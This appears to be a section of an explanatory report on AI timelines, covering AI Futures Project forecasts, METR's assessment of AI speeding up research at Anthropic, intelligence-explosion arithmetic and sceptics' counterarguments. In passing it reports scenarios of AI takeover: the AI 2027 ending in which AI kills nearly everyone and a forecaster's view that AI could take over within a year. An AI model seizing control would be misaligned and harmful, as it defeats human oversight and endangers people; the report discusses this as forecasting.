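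Once AI can do the coding, people contribute mainly research taste. The model assumes that AI's taste also improves with effective compute. Lifland's median assumption is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's, so there is a lot to gain from automating it. As AI capabilities grow further, the simulation reaches the superhuman AI researcher, then top-expert-dominating AI, and then superintelligence. Each forecaster supplies a range for every uncertain input, and running many simulations produces a spread of dates.

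At first the team used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two alternative methods.

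The method the team trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

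The forecast's weak point is its estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo's figure falls between those of an Anthropic staff survey, which averaged 4, and a METR study, which found 1.04 to 1.2. The METR result is probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by a year, to May 2029. The doubling time is also partly a judgement. Anthropic's surveys implied about two months, but Kokotajlo lengthened it because the latest model was above trend and colleagues he respects thought uplift was growing more slowly.

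The AI Futures Project's other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, and the index was rising about 15 points a year. The team extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect from a company that had just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to train models.

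All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But they aren't independent confirmations, because the same person guessed the inputs each time. The team also accepts that it may have leaned subconsciously towards the answers it already expected.

The August version also gave a lower probability of very fast progress after the automated coder is developed, because it included a delay that earlier versions had left out. A better training method has no effect until someone uses it to train a model.

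### How the team's forecasts moved

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's first well-known forecast, is a story published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. AI automates much of OpenBrain's coding in early 2026, surpasses its best programmers in March 2027, takes over its research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

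Contributors to the statistical forecast that accompanied the story disagreed with one another. Lifland's version of the model gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder target than the automated coder, but he distrusted the model and put his own median at 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other contributors expected.

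Later in 2025 the team pushed its dates back. The new AI Futures Model, published at the end of December, assumed a smaller research speed-up before AI fully automates coding. AI progress that year had also been less dramatic than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought heavy spending on reinforcement learning might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without very large jumps.

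The table gives each forecaster's median date for an automated coder since then.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from METR's data. Its revised task set showed a faster trend, and new models, including Opus 4.6, stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the 80% horizon he required from three working years to one. In the simple calculation, his two changes bring the date forward by almost two years, mostly because of the shorter doubling time.

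With a one-year requirement and four-month doublings, the worked example gave June 2029, about a year later than Kokotajlo's April median. His date was earlier largely because his model allows progress to accelerate.

In August, the new methods moved his median forecast earlier again. Lifland's forecast remained later than the model's because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

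The three agree closely about how soon it could happen, with 10th percentiles that all fell in the first half of 2027. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Kokotajlo considers a long delay unlikely, while the other two give much more weight to the possibility that the trend breaks. All these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The team moved its forecasts earlier again in November.

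### Does the trend measure the right thing?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's chart has become many people's main evidence that AI will soon be able to replace a large share of office workers. The chart's tasks are a poor sample of office work because most are software tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so the trend may describe the area where AI is improving fastest.

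METR's November results support this objection. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, Faisal reports, when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

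Results on real office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the work that their own staff give it. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

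If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor, the trend still applies, but the forecast dates move later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which adds about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Some forecasters may already have allowed for part of this delay, since one reason to require a horizon of a whole working year on tidy tasks is that real tasks are messier. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a bigger problem for the forecasts. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the benchmark's doubling time is wrong for real work, and the table above shows how much the forecast dates depend on the doubling time.

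Four months is a short time to infer a trend from, and the two measures may not be comparable. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but staff at a company can ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of their requests were impossible, no AI could reach 80% success overall. Naam also got his METR-style horizons by converting ECI scores, and he had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead on this kind of work.

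The objection about judgement is less serious for the automated coder than for later milestones, because a computer can check much of a programmer's work. Research taste is largely judgement. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste, but the testers could check the answers to those tasks too.

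## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and could that bring superintelligence by 2028?

AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, probably by more than leading forecasters expected at the start of 2026. Estimates of the speed-up vary widely, and evidence from other companies suggests a smaller effect. For superintelligence to arrive by 2028, the speed-up would probably have to keep growing through 2027.

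### How the feedback loop works

Better AI helps researchers find better methods, and better methods produce better AI. The loop speeds up only if each gain in research ability outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A simple equation shows the condition:

g = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45 / A^d

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much its methods achieve with a given amount of computing power, and g is A's growth rate. L is research labour from people and AI combined, C is the computing power available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent d sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates, which Kwa (2026) used in a July note for METR.

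Suppose doubling A also doubles L, while C stays the same. The top of the equation rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If doubling A also makes new ideas 1.3 times harder to find, software improves about 13% faster than before, and the next doubling comes sooner. If it makes them 1.6 times harder to find, progress slows by about 8%, even though AI is doing more of the research.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so with the same chips, ten times as much labour produces only about 3.5 times as much research. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which raises research input about 1.6 times even if labour stays the same.

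### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

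METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

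The main estimate implies that one year now brings almost as much progress as two years did before. But the estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well.

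METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the change look bigger.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely, and they raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9 times.

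METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

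Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the details could help other developers go faster.

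There are reasons to trust that judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations. However, METR does need companies to give it access again. One team member also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

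At least one redaction makes the public evidence look weaker than the private evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

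METR's figures measure progress on well-specified tasks, so they do not show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at running an office or choosing a research direction. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect on AI research so far comes from helping people.

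### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Cotra first separates the effect of better software from that of bigger training runs. A model's capability depends on both, and training compute has not been growing faster than before, so better software has to account for all the acceleration. If software used to supply half the growth, it now has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

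The second step accounts for experiment compute, which Cotra assumes is about as important as labour. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires a labour uplift of four to nine times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, the necessary uplift may be about ten.

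A tenfold uplift would speed up research much more than giving every researcher nine assistants would. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten people working for a day usually can't do what one person does in ten days, because some steps have to wait for others.

The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If AI had made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, and software had supplied half of the earlier growth, software would have had to improve 1.8 times as fast. That would require only about three times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

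In July, Kwa estimated that a lower uplift, about 3.5, would be enough to double the pace of research and development. He applied Greenblatt's equation directly, without Cotra's first and last steps.

### Are Anthropic's researchers really ten times faster?

Anthropic's staff think AI is already speeding up AI research. In informal Slack polls, where they voted by clicking emoji, they credited the company's strongest internal model with an average twelvefold speed-up in October. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

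People are often wrong about their own productivity. Kwa writes that in a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They were inexperienced with AI, so Anthropic's staff may judge better. But when METR (2026) surveyed technical workers this spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. AI makes it easy to do many tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, and finishing those quickly adds little value.

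Experiments, by contrast, now tend to underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers in its later study held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the study missed some of the tasks where AI helps most.

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this estimate hardly changed when he varied how easily coding could substitute for other research work.

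His estimate of the uplift did change when he varied his assumptions about the code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses almost twice as many lines to do the same job, the uplift falls to about 2. His central guess was 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

Going from 2.5 to 10 would mean that the uplift quadrupled in about half a year. Better internal models could account for some of the increase, and AI may also have begun to help with work other than coding. But that is a large increase for such a short time, and the simplest explanation is that the tenfold figure is too high.

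### Other explanations for the acceleration

One alternative is that Anthropic caught up with a change OpenAI had made earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could have caused both speedups.

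This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but the evidence for that judgement is mostly secret. The next year should help to distinguish the two explanations, because a new training method would give Anthropic a faster but steady pace, while a strong feedback loop would make the pace keep rising.

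Another possibility is that Anthropic ran more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute used for research. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips. Using Greenblatt's model, he estimates that doubling experiment compute relative to its usual trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

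Tadepalli develops the argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), where he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Under Greenblatt's weights, if labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying that 55% by the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives AI a share of 44%.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the true amount could be smaller. And if Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it would not have added them without AI, and 80% would be a fair estimate of AI's contribution. Whether the chips count as part of that contribution matters more for forecasts, because a company can move chips from other uses into experiments but eventually has to buy more.

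The table shows how much AI alone would have sped up progress under each assumption. Each figure is the increase above the old rate multiplied by AI's share.

| Overall acceleration | AI caused 80% of it | AI caused 44% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 times | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Before METR's report, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Several of the table's entries fall in or below that range, so METR's report is surprising mainly if its central estimates are about right.

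### Evidence from the wider industry

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Under Greenblatt's equation, that corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

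The question has an advantage over asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something they value. Tadepalli applies the same test to Anthropic. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to giving up frontier models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

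But researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which could already help them, so the 1.3 figure leaves out any earlier gains. OpenAI's total uplift from AI must be higher than 1.3 unless GPT-5.2 was no help at all.

Tadepalli writes that Google DeepMind's results on research automation also look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He thinks Google's recovery is further evidence against a large speedup from AI. Its latest models have become competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which should have been difficult if better internal AI was giving those two companies a decisive advantage. This evidence is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic may still have much stronger models that they haven't released.

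Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track three measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI R&D work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

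Even if AI instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger. But the first tasks a company hands over are probably the easiest, and the rest may take much longer to automate.

### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. All now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

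They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The team used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
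| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

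The six dates agree closely, but they are not independent evidence. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate or the staff polls. If AI's true contribution is 1.3 or 1.4 instead of 1.7, many of the dates would be later.

The last row is especially sensitive. It includes only simulations that the team considered very unlikely in August. In a typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's finding that AI could not yet independently make major contributions to model training gives some reason to doubt that AI's taste was this good. When the team also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

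The straight-line method is more cautious in one way, because it assumes no further acceleration from automation, but it still gives 2027. So someone who doubts that the feedback loop will strengthen could still expect a superhuman AI researcher soon, if the recent pace continues and research taste improves along with benchmark scores. METR's report provides evidence about the pace, but much less about taste.

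Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, because AI research could accelerate further. If AI now lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI could soon shorten that again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so this is one of the most important conclusions that outsiders can't check.

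Other well-known forecasters changed their views. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

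He also criticises people who changed their forecasts sharply because of METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Independent confirmation still matters, because a company preparing to go public has reasons to describe its technology as powerful.

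Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, superintelligence might not follow by 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI also requires AI to excel at nearly all other cognitive work. An automated researcher might improve AI quickly in areas where computers can check the answers, but have to wait for data from law, medicine or management. The AI Futures Project assumes that faster AI research would overcome most of these obstacles. METR's evidence doesn't favour that assumption over Tadepalli's doubts, so the chance of superintelligence by 2028 should be lower than the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then.

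## Why do some experts expect it much later or not at all?

The best-informed sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly. They doubt that automated research will keep speeding itself up, that skill at research will carry over to other work, or that society will change as fast as the technology. A few reject the idea of superintelligence altogether.

These doubts lead to different conclusions. If superintelligence arrives after 2027 or 2028, governments have more time to make the same preparations. If AI's effects build up gradually, governments can watch what it does in hospitals and courts and change the rules as they go, and no single date matters much. If superintelligence never comes, preparing for it takes effort away from other problems and could also do harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute,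 2025) that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet.

Sceptics now have to account for what AI achieved in 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists several results in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. AI found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved a Millennium Prize Problem. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis. These results weaken some sceptical arguments but have little bearing on others.

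### Automating tasks is not automating research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing. Narayanan responded with a note separating six things that people often conflate. He listed them without defining them, but the following examples show what they might look like at an AI company.

| Stage | What it might look like | Why the next stage might not follow |
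|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | A researcher gives an experiment to an AI agent and checks the result | Checking may take as long as doing the work |
| Task automation | The agent runs such experiments with nobody checking | People still decide which experiments matter |
| Process automation | AI does everything from the first idea to the finished model | It may produce more models without producing better ones |
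| Faster progress | Models improve faster than they used to | The speed-up may happen only once |
| Recursive self-improvement | Each model does the research behind a better successor | Each round may bring a smaller gain |
| Intelligence explosion | Each round is faster than the last | – |

Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they still need engineers and ship only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

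Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, explain this by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI has mainly sped up the building. In a study they cite of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases.

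That gap is roughly what one would expect from simple arithmetic. Older studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, developers would finish the whole job 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast.

The best reply is that fewer of these obstacles slow an AI company's own research. A company training a model can let agents try thousands of ideas and keep whatever raises the score, whereas a firm that sells software to hospitals has to find out what they need and take responsibility when the software fails. AI may also take over more of the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI learns to make the easier ones, but that works only while people are better at the harder ones or while law and custom require a person to make them.

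METR's November report came out after Narayanan's note and weakens one step in his argument. Automating tasks at Anthropic does seem to have sped up progress, though researchers dispute by how much. Narayanan also predicts that people will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because they will still do the vaguer work that connects the tasks. He would be wrong about this if models improved faster and faster even as people at AI companies spent less and less time on research. In September, the top level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was at zero.

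The mathematical results are less of a problem for him, because a famous conjecture provides an exact goal, while people running a research programme have to work out what their goals should be.

### Would skill at AI research carry over?

Even if AI research becomes fully automated, the next step, to top-expert-dominating AI, may still have to wait for data from the outside world. Tadepalli, who raised this objection to the November forecasts, finds it plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

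AI research suits AI unusually well. It happens on computers, experiments often produce a score within days, and there are plenty of past results to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of work that lacks these advantages. Organisations never write down much of what they know, so a model can't learn it by reading. A new medicine may need trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. A legal filing has no single correct answer, so it is hard to define a goal for a model.

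They also compare two systems that improved through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours to beat any human at chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also had a feedback loop, in which better driving produced better data, but improving them took more than two decades because every round of practice put people at risk.

AI companies are trying to get around the problem by buying practice environments for their models, which *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes as a $10 billion industry. An expert in cross-border company buyouts, for example, might design a simulated job with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents could speed this up by interviewing the experts. But each environment covers a narrow piece of work, and invertedpassion expects the resulting AI to be "jagged", far better at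 some things than at others.

A better AI might also need less data. A good lawyer learns from a few years of cases, so that much data must be enough for at least one kind of learner. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one discovery could make AI learn this efficiently in every field. Models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

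The transfer problem is the best reason to expect a delay between automated AI research and superintelligence. It doesn't show that the delay would be long, since nobody knows how much an automated researcher could improve learning from scarce data. The results in mathematics and security are weak evidence on this question, because a computer can check a proof and an attack on a program either works or fails. A model that became much better at medicine or management without new training material from those fields would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Models have become better over the past year at designing AI evaluations, work that METR's staff have to judge for themselves. That is a small sign in the same direction, though outsiders don't know what training produced the improvement.

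### Does research get harder faster than AI gets better?

Progress could also slow within AI research itself. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

For example, suppose researchers make AI software 10% better, and the company adds no people or chips. In a loop that only just sustains itself, the better software leads to another 10% gain, then another, without end. If the loop is a fifth as strong, the next gain is 2% and the one after it 0.4%, and all the gains, including the first, add up to about 12.5%. At a tenth of the strength, they add up to about 11%. In both weaker loops, AI helps to improve itself, but progress soon stops unless the company adds people or chips.

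Naam argues that good ideas become harder to find, impressive benchmark scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

Narayanan has a similar worry about science as a whole, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas, though Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

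Chips are another limit. Greenblatt's equation may be too optimistic in assuming that extra research labour, in ever larger amounts, can always make up for a shortage of chips. James Tillman, Davidson's colleague at Forethought, points out that some breakthroughs show their benefits only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers who could run only small experiments might discard the next such idea because it looked useless at that scale. Larger experiments need more chips and electricity, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

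Contrary to Naam, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The two sides disagree about whether AI's gains in research ability can outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which is the condition in Greenblatt's equation. Naam's estimate implies that they fall far short. AI companies hold most of the data that could settle this, and both Naam and the Forethought researchers want more of it made public.

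Even if AI can't sustain accelerating progress by improving software alone, slower feedback loops could. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that designs better chips, and robots that build and run chip factories. These loops would take longer because each round involves physical work.

Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which weakens that part of his case. The estimate doesn't refute his main claim, that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because such a loop can still produce a speed-up. That claim would be much harder to defend if progress kept accelerating for another year or two while chips and staff grew no faster than before.

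The mathematical proofs don't contradict his view, since he accepts that AI is already superintelligent in some narrow fields. He also expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Someone who agreed with all of this could still expect superintelligence in the 2030s, through steady progress instead of an intelligence explosion.

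### Using a technology takes longer than inventing it

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument would apply even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived tomorrow. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and people's adoption of those products as separate stages. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan described a fourth and slowest stage, in which organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. He thinks this stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software.

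Their main example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, kept everything else as it was, and gained little. Electricity's main advantage was that it could power a machine anywhere in the factory, which let owners arrange the whole factory around a production line. That took about 40 years and required new buildings, new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labour laws.

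Unreliable AI slows adoption further. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The benchmarks his team examined would give the same score to a model that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and one that fails 30% of the time on every task. A firm can safely hand the first model the tasks it always gets right, but somebody has to check everything the second one does.

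Slow diffusion is mainly a reason to expect gradual effects rather than late superintelligence, because a laboratory can use a new system in its own research before others adopt it. It delays the forecast date only if the forecaster defines the milestone by its effects on society, as Ord does, or if slow sales leave AI companies short of money or data. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that money could matter because companies justify part of their spending on frontier models by expecting wide use, which has to overcome lawsuits, regulations, old computer systems and political opposition.

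One objection to the comparison with electricity is that a motor could not help to redesign the factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could plan a firm's reorganisation, write the software for it and train the staff. It could not so easily pass a law or win over a reluctant profession, and those steps may determine how fast AI spreads. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* argues instead that Narayanan and Kapoor could be entirely right about diffusion and still be wrong to call AI normal. Earlier kinds of automation left people with other work to move to, but advanced AI combined with humanoid robots might not, however slowly they spread.

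The security results are the hardest to reconcile with the diffusion argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks and benefits arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That is true of cyberattacks too, but a single group can deploy AI for an attack without anyone else reorganising, so AI's harms could spread much faster than its benefits. The growth in AI-written code is weaker evidence against their view because it happened within workflows that people still run. They would be clearly wrong if large firms in regulated industries replaced whole departments with AI in a year or two, without redesigning the work, and saw large gains.

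Even if they are right, "decades" may not be very long. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, notes that before ChatGPT most people would have considered that timescale for AI quite fast.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

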